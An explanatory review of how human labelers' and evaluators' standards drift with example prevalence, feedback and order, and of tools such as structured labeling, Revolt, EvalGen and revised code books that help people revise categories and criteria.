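The low-prevalence effect is the more dependable of the two effects. Caruso and colleagues found it across many kinds of search task, and trial-by-trial feedback increased it by about one standard deviation, although the estimate is rough. Removing feedback therefore seems to shrink the effect in visual search without reversing it.

*The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* (2025) reports two successful replications of prevalence-induced concept change with colors. In another test, people rated how similar colors were without categorizing them. Their ratings also depended on whether the colors were evenly mixed or 90% from one category, so the mix may change how items look to people as well as how they label them.

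The same work found that both the range-frequency rule and criterion-setting theory could predict the size and timing of the shift. In criterion-setting theory, each item and answer slightly moves the threshold that the person uses for the next item. These small changes happen all the time and add up when most are in the same direction, so the theory doesn't treat a changing mix as a special case.

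The results are less consistent for complicated images. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe had 25 novices and 21 medical professionals look for blast cells, abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukemia, while the share of blasts fell from 50% to 20%. With feedback, both groups became stricter about what they called a blast, though the professionals changed less. Without feedback, neither group's criterion changed significantly. Of three earlier face-matching studies, all without feedback, one found that the category widened, one found that it widened slightly, and one found no significant change.

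In 2022, Devine and colleagues reported that young women who saw more and more thin bodies became more likely to call ambiguous bodies overweight. Clearer Thinking repeated the experiment in 2024 with 201 participants, compared with 419 in the original, and found no significant effect. But the replication was a weak test of the idea, because participants rarely saw ambiguous bodies once most of the bodies shown were thin. Both studies set the line between "thin" and "overweight" at a body mass index of about 20, so the bodies that people actually found ambiguous, between about 23 and 32, counted as "overweight".

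Albrecht and Spektor doubt that the effect is a purely statistical response to the mix of examples, because Devine's group found it in judgments of women's bodies but not men's. Cultural expectations may affect which boundaries move.

They also describe a 2022 follow-up in which Levari reduced or eliminated the effect by adding more extreme examples of the rare category. Under the range-frequency rule, this should work because more extreme examples stretch the range, which lowers R for everything in the middle and offsets the rise in F. The botanical garden's page got a "yes" once 70% of the other pages fell below it. To bring J back to 0.5, the range would have to stretch by a third, lowering R from 0.4 to 0.3. A project could try this by occasionally showing labelers an unmistakable example, though Levari's result does not show that it would work with real documents.

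### What labelers carry over from earlier items

Order can matter even when two labelers see the same mix. In the blast-cell study, some novices did the feedback part first, which ended with 240 cells, only 20% of them blasts. They then began the part without feedback, where half the cells were blasts again, and their average criterion there was 0.89. Novices who started without feedback had an average criterion of 0.04 on the same mix. At a d′ of 0.7, roughly the novices' level, a person with a criterion of 0.04 would find about 62% of the blasts, and one with a criterion of 0.89 only about 29%.

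The strict novices did not become less strict over time. Their criterion was 0.83 over the first 60 cells and 0.91 over the last 60. With no feedback, they had little reason to suspect that blasts had become common again. The professionals who started without feedback were already fairly strict, with a criterion of 0.37, perhaps because blasts are rare in their everyday work. The examples a labeler saw in earlier jobs may therefore also affect their criterion.

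According to Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, *How one block of trials influences the next* (2022), a large online study of skin lesions, found a similar carry-over. People became stricter after a block with feedback and few targets, and more generous after a block with feedback and more targets. Blocks without feedback had no reliable effect on the next block. Items with feedback at the start of a labeling job could therefore affect how strictly people judge much of what follows.

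Carry-over can also be useful. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers inserted short bursts with frequent targets and feedback between long stretches with rare targets and no feedback. People stayed more willing to say "yes" during the long stretches, so they found more of the rare targets.

### Why a majority vote can make rare-target errors worse

A majority vote relies on individual errors cancelling out. Epping, Caplin and colleagues show in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) that this can fail when the rarity of the target pushes everyone's errors in the same direction.

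They first reanalysed two experiments in which university students sorted 300 images of white blood cells into blasts and non-blasts. In one, 39 students worked through blocks in which 25%, 50% or 75% of the cells were blasts. In the other, 57 students saw blocks with 50% blasts and then a long series with either 10% or 90% blasts. The students received no feedback after practice, but the researchers told them the proportion of blasts before every block. As blasts became rarer, students missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms.

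For each image, Epping and colleagues repeatedly drew seven students' answers at random and took the majority. This usually reduced both misses and false alarms. But the majority made more misses than a single student in the 10% blocks and more false alarms in the 90% blocks, and in both cases larger groups did worse than smaller ones.

The reason is that in the 10% blocks the average student missed 51.1% of the blasts. Suppose every student has the same chance p = 0.489 of recognising a blast, and their answers are independent. A majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

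p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.1169 + 0.3666 = 0.484

Three students voting together recognise a blast 48.4% of the time, slightly less often than one student does. Seven would recognise it about 47.6% of the time, and 101 about 41%. Voting makes the more likely answer even more likely, and for a rare target that answer can be wrong.

The drop from 48.9% to 48.4% is tiny. It matters more that the project has paid for extra labels that bring no improvement on the cases where it most needs one. The problem would also be hard to see in overall accuracy, because blasts are so rare.

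### A field experiment with feedback and probabilities

Epping and colleagues then tried two remedies with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for small prizes by labeling medical images. A third of the images in each contest were gold-standard items, which determined the prizes and on which users got immediate feedback. Users got no feedback on the other two thirds, which were the images to be labeled. Blasts made up 20% of these in every condition.

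The researchers made blasts either 20% or 50% of the gold-standard items, and had users either answer yes or no, or move a slider to show how likely the cell was to be a blast. The platform scored slider answers with a rule that rewards people for reporting their true confidence.

When 20% of the feedback items were blasts, individual users missed about 35–40% of the blasts among the other images they labeled and mislabeled about 10–15% of the normal cells as blasts. When half of the feedback items were blasts, users missed fewer blasts and mislabeled more normal cells, so the two error rates were much closer. The proportion of blasts among the other images was the same in both cases, so the feedback items alone had moved the boundary.

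Balanced feedback reduces misses but increases false alarms. With four normal cells for every blast, an extra percentage point of false alarms creates four times as many wrong labels as an extra point of misses. Whether balanced feedback is worthwhile therefore depends on how much worse it is to overlook a blast than to flag a healthy cell.

Sliders helped when the researchers combined the answers of nine people per image. When blasts made up 20% of the feedback, combining nine yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the blasts, and averaging nine slider answers missed considerably fewer. A "no" from someone who is 45% sure that a cell is a blast counts the same as a "no" from someone who is 2% sure, but averaging the probabilities keeps that difference.

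The researchers also corrected the probabilities after the fact, which they call recalibration. They used the gold-standard items, where the truth is known, to fit two numbers, α and β, in the formula

ln[f(p) / (1 − f(p))] = α ln[p / (1 − p)] + β

Here p is the stated probability and f(p) is the corrected one. β moves all the probabilities up or down, and α spreads them out or pulls them together. They first fitted the formula separately for each user, then averaged nine corrected answers and fitted it again to those averages. The table shows the results when blasts made up 20% of the feedback. A probability above one half, corrected or uncorrected, counts as "blast".

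| Labels | Blasts missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One user, yes/no or slider | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One user, slider, corrected for that user | about 58% | about 3% |
| Nine users, yes/no | 28% | under 3% |
| Nine users, slider, corrected for each user only | about 55% | under 3% |
| Nine users, slider, corrected for each user and then for the group | about 9% | about 3% |

Correcting each user separately made the results worse. Epping and colleagues suggest that each person sees too few gold-standard items for a stable correction, so the correction can overshoot when blasts are rare. The group averages were still informative but far too low. In one example dataset, about three quarters of the images with an average between 29% and 43% were blasts, but all counted as "no".

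The second correction raised such averages above one half. With illustrative values of α = 2 and β = 2.25, an average of 36% becomes 75%, while an average of 10% stays at about 10%, so the correction can recover most of the missed blasts while adding few false alarms. The miss rate also now fell steadily as the group grew, which made additional labelers useful again.

Finally, the researchers trained image-recognition networks on each set of labels and tested them against the true answers on new images. The networks' errors largely followed those in the labels. Networks trained on the yes-or-no labels from the condition with 20% blasts in the feedback missed 24% of the blasts, slightly fewer than the 28% missed in the labels. Among networks from that condition, those trained on the group-corrected labels missed the fewest. But every set of networks gave less trustworthy probabilities than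 the labels it was trained on, so a model's probabilities still need to be checked even after the labels are corrected.

The evidence comes from one yes-or-no task and 300 distinct cells, 150 of which appeared in several rotations to create the right mix. The users had also chosen to enter the contests. The correction depends on items with known answers, which a project may not be able to produce for a category whose boundary is a matter of opinion.

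### When software chooses the examples

Software often determines the mix of examples a labeler sees. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe note that in many large hospitals an automated analyser screens blood samples first, so the technologist sees a higher share of abnormal cells than the patients have.

Active learning should have a similar effect, though this is an inference, since none of the experiments above tested it. Suppose a labeler starts with a random sample in which 5% of the pages are about travel. Once the program has learned a rough boundary, it mainly selects pages near that boundary, and perhaps half of those are about travel. The labeler then sees a shift like the one in Levari's Study 5, where the share of blue dots rose from 6% to 50% and students became stricter about what counted as blue.

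The pages the program selects are also borderline, so their labels are the most likely to change if the labeler's standard shifts. If the labeler becomes stricter, the program will learn a narrower boundary and choose the next pages to ask about near that boundary. Having the labeler label some early borderline pages again later would show whether this had happened.

If each labeler saw the items in a different random order, order effects would no longer push everyone's labels for the same item in the same direction. The effects of the mix would remain, because everyone would still see the same share of travel pages.

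## Tools that let labelers group, revise and defer decisions

Kulesza and colleagues designed structured labeling for labelers who change their minds for a good reason and want their early labels to follow the new rule. The labeler still answers yes or no, but also sorts the items under each answer into small groups, so they can later relabel a whole group at once. Shuffling the items or balancing the feedback may stop the mix of examples from moving a labeler's boundary, but neither helps the labeler revise earlier labels.

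### Sorting cats into groups

Amershi explains the idea using a tool that shows one item at a time with the question "Is this a cat?" In the traditional version, the labeler picks one of two answers and sees only the running totals, such as four cats and three non-cats after seven items. If one of the seven was a poster of a cat and the labeler can't remember how they labeled it, they can't find out from the totals.

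The structured version keeps the two top-level categories, Cat and Not Cat, but each can hold several groups. Obvious items go into "Definitely Cat" or "Definitely Not Cat". When a cat poster appears, the labeler can start a new group and tag it "Cat Poster". The labeler later adds groups tagged "Lions" and "Blogs", and the example ends with ten items in five groups of two. Unlike a plain "yes", the tags remind the labeler what each group was for.

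Suppose the labeler has put the posters and blogs under Cat and the lions under Not Cat. Three kinds of revision are then possible:

- If the project turns out to want the whole cat family, the labeler moves "Lions" to Cat, and both lion labels change together.
- If posters and blogs raise the same question, whether a page about cats counts when no live cat is present, the labeler can merge them and settle it once.
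- If some posters show photographs and others cartoons, the labeler can split the group and treat the two halves differently.

Grouping saves almost no time with ten items, but it can save much more with a large set. Suppose a labeler has rejected 600 of 1,000 pages, including 20 about lions, and then decides that lions count. Without groups, rereading the rejected pages at five seconds each would take 50 minutes. Moving a group takes a few seconds, whether it holds 20 pages or 200. Sorting pages into groups takes extra time up front, however. If 100 pages needed a group and each took three extra seconds to place, sorting would add five minutes, which would be wasted if no rule ever changed.

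Researchers who work on concept drift deal with old labels more easily, by discarding them or giving them less weight. The University of Cambridge's *IWML Lecture 5*, on the design of labeling tools, repeats the 2014 paper's objection that such methods do nothing to help people refine their idea of a category. These methods would also waste good labels here. If the labeler who stopped accepting botanical gardens at page 300 discarded everything before that point, 300 labels would be lost to remove about six bad ones.

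However, moving a group relabels only the items the labeler put in it. The first few lions may have gone into "Definitely Not Cat" before the labeler realised that lions needed a decision. If five of the 20 lions are there, moving the "Lions" group corrects the other 15 labels and leaves five that contradict them. The earliest labels are the most likely to be missed, because people create a group after noticing a pattern, which usually takes more than one example.

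### Putting a decision off

The web-page version of the tool had a third top-level category, "could be", alongside "yes" and "no". A labeler who can't decide about lions can collect them there and wait until they have seen enough to judge. Without that option, they would have to make an ad hoc decision about the first lion and then repeat or contradict it for later ones.

The "could be" category is useful only if someone comes back to it. A yes-or-no model can't learn from a page labeled neither yes nor no, so any group still in "could be" at the end either drops out of the training data or gets a hurried decision. These pages are near the boundary, where the model has the least other information.

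Some items that a labeler hesitates over don't belong in such a group. The University of Cambridge notes point out that some items are impossible to rate, for example because the file is damaged, and that labeling suffers when a tool has no way to mark them. Deferring the decision may well help settle what to do about lions, but it won't make a damaged file ratable. If a tool had a single "unsure" button for both kinds of item, the requester (the person who commissioned the labels) could not tell which items needed a rule and which needed deleting.

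### How the assisted version suggests a group

Kulesza and colleagues also built an assisted version, which uses an animation and a yellow star to recommend a group for the current page. It shows an automatic summary of each group's contents below the labeler's own tag. It also shows thumbnails of similar pages in the dataset, which help the labeler judge whether there are enough of them to justify a new group.

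A related patent, *Structured labeling to facilitate concept evolution in machine learning*, lists ways to calculate the similarity behind such suggestions. One ingredient is TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency", which gives each word on a page a weight. In a common version, the weight is

weight = tf × ln(N / df)

where tf is the number of times the word appears on the page, N is the number of pages in the collection, and df is the number of pages that contain the word. A word that appears on every page gets a weight of zero, since ln(1) = 0. A rare word gets a high weight, because sharing it says more about what two pages have in common.

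The weights turn each page into a list of numbers, one per word. Cosine similarity then compares two lists, a and b:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

With no negative weights, the result ranges from 0, for pages that share no weighted words, to 1, for pages that use the same words in the same proportions. Dividing by the two square roots keeps long pages from scoring higher just because they contain more words.

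Suppose a labeler working through 1,000 pages opens a new one, having already filed one page under "Cat Poster" and another under "Lions". To keep the sums short, only three words count:

| Word | Pages with the word | ln(N / df) | Uses on the new page | Uses on the poster page | Uses on the lion page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 500 | 0.69 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| poster | 20 | 3.91 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| lion | 50 | 3.00 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

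With raw word counts, the new page has a similarity of 0.87 to the poster page and 0.72 to the lion page, because "cat" appears often in all three. With TF-IDF weights, the similarities are 0.98 and 0.10, so "Cat Poster" is the obvious suggestion.

A group normally holds several pages, so the tool also needs a rule for comparing one page with many. The patent mentions the "shortest link", which in clustering usually means the similarity to the closest member. Suppose a new page scores 0.70, 0.10 and 0.10 against the three pages in "Blogs", and 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40 against the three in "Cat Poster". The closest-member rule would pick "Blogs" because of its one close match, while averaging would pick "Cat Poster". The closest-member rule suits a group with varied contents, but one misfiled page can bring similar pages into the group.

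Shared words are a rough guide to which pages raise the same question. A page about hiring a botanical garden for weddings may share more words with pages about hotels and caterers than with pages about other botanical gardens, yet the labeler would want to decide about all the gardens together. The patent's suggestions also apply only to items the labeler has not yet categorized, so they would not find the five lions already in "Definitely Not Cat".

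Each suggestion also includes an answer. "Lions" is under Not Cat, so a labeler who accepts the starred group also answers "no". This helps if the labeler still agrees with the rule and has merely forgotten it, but it may also preserve a poor early decision. EluciDebug, an email-sorting program that Kulesza and others presented in 2015, would have a similar problem. It learns from the messages a user has already filed and suggests a folder for the next one, so a user who changed their mind would probably keep seeing suggestions based on the old rule until they had overruled enough of them.

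The patent includes a database that logs the user's actions, including the tags and the time spent tagging and sorting. This log could help researchers as much as labelers. The nine experts' two sets of labels showed that their standards had probably changed, but not when. If the log also kept the order of events, it would show which page a labeler had reached when they created a group for botanical gardens and when they moved it.

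### More revisions and more consistent labels

Kulesza and colleagues ran five experiments, including a controlled lab study, and found that people labeled more consistently with structured labeling than with traditional labeling. Amershi adds that people revised significantly more labels with the structured tools and preferred them to the traditional tool. People also used the groups when they were available, even though they could organise as much or as little as they liked.

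The rise in revisions came with more consistent labels, which indecision alone would not have produced. Both results fit the intended explanation, that people with ordinary tools also change their minds but leave the old labels alone because finding them is too much work. The size of a revision count depends on the counting rule, since moving a group of ten pages can count as one decision or as ten changed labels.

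Labels can become more consistent without getting closer to what the project needs. For example, if the project wants lions to count as cats, a labeler might still put the first lion under Not Cat and make a group for it. Because the group stays in view, the labeler adds the next 19 lions to it, and all 20 labels are consistent but wrong. A labeler who used an ordinary tool and decided afresh each time might have got 12 of them right by accident.

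The structured labels are still better, provided that someone reviews the groups. A colleague who sees "Lions" under Not Cat can correct all 20 labels in one move, whereas the eight wrong labels in the other set are scattered among hundreds of right ones. The gain in validity depends on this review, which a measure of consistency does not capture.

None of the findings Amershi lists concerns a trained model's accuracy, so they don't show whether the groups lead to a better model. The argument that they should is that learning algorithms rely on similar inputs having similar outputs, according to the University of Cambridge notes, and contradictory labels break that rule. If a model can't tell 20 lion pages apart, and 12 are labeled "cat" and eight "not cat", it can match at most 12 of the labels. Making all 20 labels agree removes that limit, but if the pages are all wrongly labeled "not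 cat", the model will learn to reject lions more reliably than before.

Amershi also suggests that the groups contain information a project could use after labeling. The project could measure a model's accuracy on each group, since a model that gets 950 of 1,000 pages right might still get only six of the 20 lions right. It could also train a model on the groups. The patent's claims cover training on the groups as well as on the top-level answers. If the requester moved lions from one answer to the other, a model trained on groups would need a new rule for converting its predictions, but no new labels.

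### Ranking items before drawing the line

Grouping lets labelers put off the choice between yes and no for a few awkward items. In Assess MS, a project to assess multiple sclerosis from videos of patients, neurologists at first graded each short clip, sometimes for one or two whole workdays at a stretch. The researchers then asked them to compare clips with one another and reconstructed the grades from the comparisons, so the neurologists no longer had to grade any clip directly.

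According to the University of Cambridge notes, SorTable let neurologists sort a whole set of videos on a touch screen. Looking at several videos at once makes use of short-term memory, and when a neurologist selected one, the screen automatically showed its left and right neighbours. Neurologists could also stack videos that looked the same, which can greatly reduce the number of comparisons. Comparing every pair of 12 videos takes 66 comparisons, but if the videos form four stacks, comparing one video from each takes six.

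This approach should protect against the changes in criterion described in the previous section. Suppose a neurologist becomes stricter after lunch and grades clips as "moderate" that would have been "mild" in the morning. The order of the clips from least to most severe stays the same, so a researcher can apply one cutoff to the whole order afterwards. But if the neurologist began to care more about tremor than about speed, the afternoon's ranking would no longer match the morning's.

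According to the notes, the new labels improved the algorithm's accuracy by 10%. Structured labeling lacks this kind of evidence. However, the result doesn't isolate the effect of a steadier standard, because side-by-side viewing may also have helped the neurologists notice small differences they would have missed in separate clips.

The researchers could also have used TrueSkill, a rating method originally built to match players in online games, to pick the most informative comparisons and so reduce the number of labels needed. The project found that this worked poorly in practice for human labelers, because the most informative comparisons tend to be between similar videos, which are more tiring to tell apart than very different ones. Active learning, which also selects borderline items, has the same weakness.

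### Revolt: asking a crowd to find the hard cases

Structured labeling relies on one person to notice, group and decide about the awkward items. Many projects instead hire a crowd, and the requester tries to write guidelines that anticipate every difficulty. *Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) argues that writing such guidelines is often prohibitively hard, even for concepts that seem simple. When the guidelines have gaps, workers fill them in differently. Screening out workers who disagree does not solve the problem, and may punish people who honestly read the instructions differently.

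Revolt uses these disagreements to find the gaps. The work has three stages:

1. **Vote.** Several workers label each item. If they agree, the item keeps that label.
2. **Explain.** Where they disagree, each worker writes down the reason for their choice.
3. **Categorize.** Workers use the explanations to sort the disputed items into groups of the same kind.

The requester then decides whether to accept or reject each group, so nobody has to anticipate the disputed cases before labeling begins. For a question about cars, for example, workers might disagree about toy cars and about photographs taken from inside a car, and the requester could accept one group and reject the other.

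Chang and colleagues compared Revolt with traditional crowdsourced labeling and found that it produced high-quality labels without guidelines.

Having the workers vote again would remove careless mistakes, but it would not settle what "car" covers. A worker who thinks toy cars count has no reason to change that answer, and a worker who goes along with the others may be abandoning the definition the requester intended.

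If the workers have grouped the toy cars correctly, each requester can include or exclude all of them with a single decision.

### Limits of Revolt

A method like Revolt is hard to score fairly because its final labels depend on a requester's decisions about the groups. If an experiment takes those decisions from the gold labels (the correct answers) that it also uses for scoring, then unlike ordinary voting, Revolt receives some of the answers in advance.

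Part of any gain in such an experiment could come from dividing the items finely. Suppose each group gets the label that most of its items have in the gold set. A group containing a single item would then always be right, however poorly the workers understood it. Even random groups of five, drawn from items that are half positive and half negative, would score about 69%, compared with 50% for coin-flipping, because the larger side of each group counts as correct. A good test would therefore also include a count of the groups the requester has to decide about.

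An experiment of this kind would still be useful, because a requester knows something that the crowd doesn't, and the method is meant to bring that knowledge in late. But real requesters would decide after looking at a few examples from each group, and would sometimes choose wrongly. They might also change their minds while working through the groups, and then the requester's concept would be evolving instead of the crowd's. That would at least be easier to handle, because the requester would have a few dozen groups to reconsider instead of thousands of items.

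Gold labels also define what counts as an error. Without guidelines, a worker who labels a toy car "car" may be making a reasonable choice that differs from the gold label. The accuracy of a crowd without guidelines therefore depends on how often workers guess the definition behind the gold labels, as well as how carefully they look at the images.

Revolt can also miss labeling errors, because an item reaches the requester only if workers disagree about it. Suppose three workers vote independently, and each has an 80% chance of accepting some kind of image that the requester would reject. All three accept it with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, so about half of these images would enter the training set undiscussed and with the wrong label. Nearly all the rest would go on to the later stages. The method works worst when workers share an assumption that the requester doesn't hold, and best when a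 question divides them evenly.

Revolt also takes more work than ordinary crowd labeling. If three workers vote on each of 1,000 items and disagree about 200, the voting takes 3,000 judgments. Having three workers explain and then categorize each disputed item adds 1,200 more, and writing an explanation takes longer than voting. The extra work grows with the number of disputed items, so it is greatest for the concepts that most need Revolt. But the requester doesn't have to spend time writing full guidelines, and can reuse the groups if the definition changes later.

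### Tools for changing the categories themselves

Structured labeling and Revolt both start from a fixed yes-or-no question. Analysts often open a large collection of documents with only a loose idea of what the categories should be, and *The Exploratory Labeling Assistant* (2018) addresses this situation. These analysts improve their categories as they read, which the paper compares to concept evolution. An analyst can do this by hand with a small collection, but for tens of thousands of documents the paper proposes that the analyst and the software share the work.

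The analyst's problem is harder than the cat labeler's in one way, because adding a category can affect any document already labeled, while moving lions from Not Cat to Cat affects only the lions. If an analyst has sorted customer complaints into "delivery" and "product quality" and then adds "packaging", some complaints from each older category may belong in the new one.

In DynamicLabels (Park et al., 2024), a machine-learning practitioner drafts a set of labels and crowdworkers respond with labels of their own. The tool then displays measures and suggestions based on the responses, to help the practitioner see where the draft is weak. In a study with two datasets, sixteen people each used both DynamicLabels and a comparison tool. With DynamicLabels, they understood and explored the feedback better, and found conflicts and edge cases that they might otherwise have overlooked.

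In Revolt, the requester decides what to do with groups that a crowd has made, while in DynamicLabels the crowd's answers can change the list of categories. This could expose a badly drawn category before anyone labels the full dataset, when changing it still takes little work. However, the reported benefits concern how people revised their label sets, and labelers won't necessarily apply a set more consistently just because its designer understands it better.

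### The price in time

*FARPLS* (2024) directly measured how extra help affects labeling time, though for a different kind of task. People compared pairs of robot movements and said which they preferred. One group used a baseline system, and the other used a system that also displayed information about features of the movements. The second group's choices were more consistent, but they took significantly longer.

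People in the baseline group took 1,350 seconds on average, or about 22 minutes. The reported test statistic and confidence interval imply that the group given extra information took roughly 530 seconds longer, or about 31 minutes in total, an increase of nearly 40%. In the time it takes to label 100 pairs with the extra information, a project could have people label about 139 without it, or label 100 and then repeat 39 of them to check their self-consistency.

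The time gap between the groups may shrink on a longer job. Time per pair fell in both groups as people became familiar with the task and with their own criteria for comparing movements, and it fell more steeply in the group with the extra information. Part of that steeper fall may only reflect people learning to use a more complicated screen. The extra time that structured labeling takes probably also falls during a job, since labelers create most of the groups early on and can put later items into existing ones.

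## Written criteria that are revised while labeling goes on

Most projects try to prevent inconsistent labels by giving labelers written guidelines. If the guidelines say that botanical gardens don't count as gardening, labelers don't have to make up their own rule partway through. But people who write guidelines tend to discover that they need such a rule the same way labelers do, by coming across an example the guidelines don't cover.

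Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* that a complete definition is hard to write in advance because people may grasp a concept only intuitively and can rarely list every case it might have to cover. The definition may be too loose to settle the concept's scope, or so tight that it excludes cases that belong. The researchers asked an expert on hateful content to score three structured definitions of hate-based rhetoric, two produced by a language model and one adapted from published academic work. All three scored 1 out of 5 for clarity. This is one person's opinion, and the published definition was not written for the format the researchers put it into, but careful definitions can apparently still leave an expert unsatisfied.

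Agreement can also depend on who applies the guidelines. In *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024), experts agreed with one another more than crowdworkers did, although both groups used the same finished guidelines. Language models also labeled texts using either a first version of the guidelines or a refined one, and their labels were compared with the experts' majority vote. The refined guidelines always gave higher agreement. However, the experts had used the refined guidelines too, so the comparison favored that version. It shows that the revision changed the standard enough to affect the labels, but not that the new standard was better.

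### A code book that changed chapter by chapter

*Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes the usual way to develop guidelines. Several people label the same documents, and the team measures their agreement and revises the guidelines to remove ambiguities. People who join later practise on documents with known answers. If their agreement with those answers is too low, the team can retrain them, but the preferred response is to revise the guidelines again.

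*Concept Annotation for Intelligent Textbooks* (Wang, Chau and colleagues, 2020) documents such a project round by round. Three graduate students marked the technical concepts in the first 16 chapters of a textbook on information retrieval, the field behind search engines. Each week, each student spent two to three hours marking one chapter alone. The group then spent another two to three hours discussing disagreements and proposing rules for their guidelines, which they called the code book.

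The first code book was short. It defined a concept as a word or short phrase with a specific meaning in computer science, and gave two example sentences. By the end it had ten more rules:

| Round | Rules added |
|---|---|
| 1 | Mark only nouns and noun phrases; mark abbreviations of concepts; leave out general adjectives such as "long" |
| 2 | If two noun phrases are concepts, their combination is one too |
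| 3 | Separate concepts joined by "and" or "or" |
| 5 | Mark every variation of a concept, such as "multi-term query" |
| 6 | Mark specialist terms from related fields such as statistics; ignore abbreviations in brackets |
| 8 | Keep punctuation that belongs to a term |
| 9 | Mark well-known and important examples |

Some later rules changed what the earlier ones implied. In chapter 4, a student following the code book had good reason to mark "idf" in "inverse document frequency (idf)", because abbreviations of concepts counted. In chapter 7, the same student would have left it out. The procedure has no step for applying a new rule to earlier chapters. The code book was complete only for chapters 10 to 16, so the students first marked the other nine chapters under an incomplete set of rules.

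After two rounds, the group found that agreement was low mainly because people had overlooked concepts that they agreed should count. No extra rule would prevent these slips, so the project added a step in which the students looked at one another's marks and corrected their own before the meeting.

Across the book, the number of concept mentions marked by all three students rose 20% after discussion, from 2,647 to 3,175. Wang and colleagues say that agreement rose gradually as the procedure developed, but they give no figures by round. A rise would be hard to interpret anyway, since people who have seen each other's answers will agree more even if the code book is no clearer.

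The team added no rules after round 9, which the researchers take as a sign that the code book may be nearly complete. One student left after eleven weeks, and the group still added no rules when a newcomer took over. This makes the claim more convincing, because a newcomer doesn't yet share the group's unwritten habits, though the two remaining students could have passed those habits on at the weekly meetings.

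Labelers may still disagree after guidelines have been revised repeatedly. For *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), researchers developed guidelines over several iterations for marking errors in texts that language models had written from structured data. Seven people then marked the same 12 texts. Their average F1 score, which measures overlap from 0 to 1, was 0.444. If two people marked equal amounts, a little under half of what one marked would match what the other marked.

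### EvalGen and criteria drift

Developers who build products on language models face the same problem when they decide what counts as a good output. Suppose a shop uses a model to write thousands of product descriptions. Nobody can read them all, so the developer writes automatic checks, called assertions, that pass or fail each description. One assertion might count the words, and another might use a second language model to check whether the description mentions a bad review.

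Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, built a tool called EvalGen to help developers write such checks and test whether the checks match their own judgment. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the developer's prompt and suggests criteria in plain words. The developer can edit or delete these and add others.
2. A language model writes candidate assertions for each criterion, either as program code or as instructions for a model that acts as a grader.
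3. While this is happening, the developer marks sample outputs "good" or "bad".
4. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the assertion that best fits the developer's grades, and displays a report on the fit.

The fit depends on two numbers. Coverage is the share of "bad" outputs that the assertions fail, and the false failure rate (FFR) is the share of "good" outputs that they wrongly fail. EvalGen combines them as

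alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − FFR) / [coverage + (1 − FFR)]

In a test on 100 product descriptions, coverage was 0.73 and FFR was 0.39, so alignment, the harmonic mean of coverage and 1 − FFR, was 0.66.

This calculation uses the developer's grades as a fixed standard. To see how developers would use the tool, the researchers recruited nine practitioners through a Twitter post, all with experience building language-model products. Participants had up to 40 minutes to check a model that picked out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and described them. They thought aloud as they worked. Six let EvalGen suggest criteria immediately, one wrote a criterion first, and two graded some outputs before choosing any criteria.

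Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two people, for example, first required everything the model extracted to be a proper noun. After seeing how the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Another participant hadn't considered whether the model could extract "Nike" from a tweet that contained only "#Nike". "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this person said.

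Shankar and colleagues named this change "criteria drift". People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out their criteria by grading. Even people who started with the grading kept refining their criteria as they graded more.

Criteria drift closely resembles concept evolution, but the developer also influences the items. A person sorting web pages can't change the pages, but a developer can rewrite the prompt, and the new outputs may require decisions that the old ones didn't. The change from "all" to "most" also seems different from a labeler's discovery of botanical gardens. The two people may have thought harder about what they needed, or they may have settled for what the model could do. Settling for what the model can do is a problem when the goal is to compare models against a fixed standard.

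Drift can also mislead the tool. Suppose a developer grades 20 outputs. Five contain only proper nouns, five contain hardly any, and ten contain mostly proper nouns. The developer marks the first five of those ten "bad", changes their mind, and marks the other five "good". The 20 grades are now split evenly between "good" and "bad".

An assertion that requires all proper nouns fails every "bad" output but also five of the ten "good" ones, so its alignment is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.67. An assertion that requires mostly proper nouns fails only five of the ten "bad" outputs and none of the "good" ones, so its alignment is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, also 0.67. Because the scores are equal, EvalGen could not identify which rule the developer ended up with. If the developer regraded the first five mixed outputs as "good", the looser assertion would score 1.0 and the stricter one 0.5.

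One participant twice marked an output "bad" only to stay consistent with earlier grades. This would make the grades more consistent but a worse record of what the participant wants.

### Criteria written before and after seeing outputs

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, ran a study partly to look for criteria drift. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had received help from a dietitian or tutor. Each person considered three requests to a language model, such as dietary advice for someone with Crohn's disease or a hint for a student partway through an equation. Participants first spent about ten minutes writing criteria from the request alone. Then they read three models' answers and spent about 15 minutes revising and adding to their list. Five language models did the same exercise.

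Everyone's criteria changed in the second phase, most visibly the dietitians'. On average, a dietitian wrote no criteria about layout or how easy an answer was to understand before seeing the answers, and 5.6 afterwards. New or revised criteria about asking the user follow-up questions fell from an average of 2.6 to 0.6. The earlier criteria still applied, but reading the answers had shifted the dietitians' attention away from follow-up questions.

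Some of the additions corrected errors nobody had foreseen. When an answer recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, a dietitian added a rule against both. Other additions seem to imitate the outputs. After one answer began by saying that a product was a poor choice for the user, a dietitian required answers to give that verdict right away. Once they had seen the outputs, experts, lay people and models all wrote criteria around features the outputs already had, so their lists became more alike.

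This was clearest in the language models, whose first criteria mostly restated the request and whose later ones described what was in the answers rather than what was missing. For one nutrition request, a model's criterion required the answer to explain how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, while a dietitian wanted the term "glycemic index" left out.

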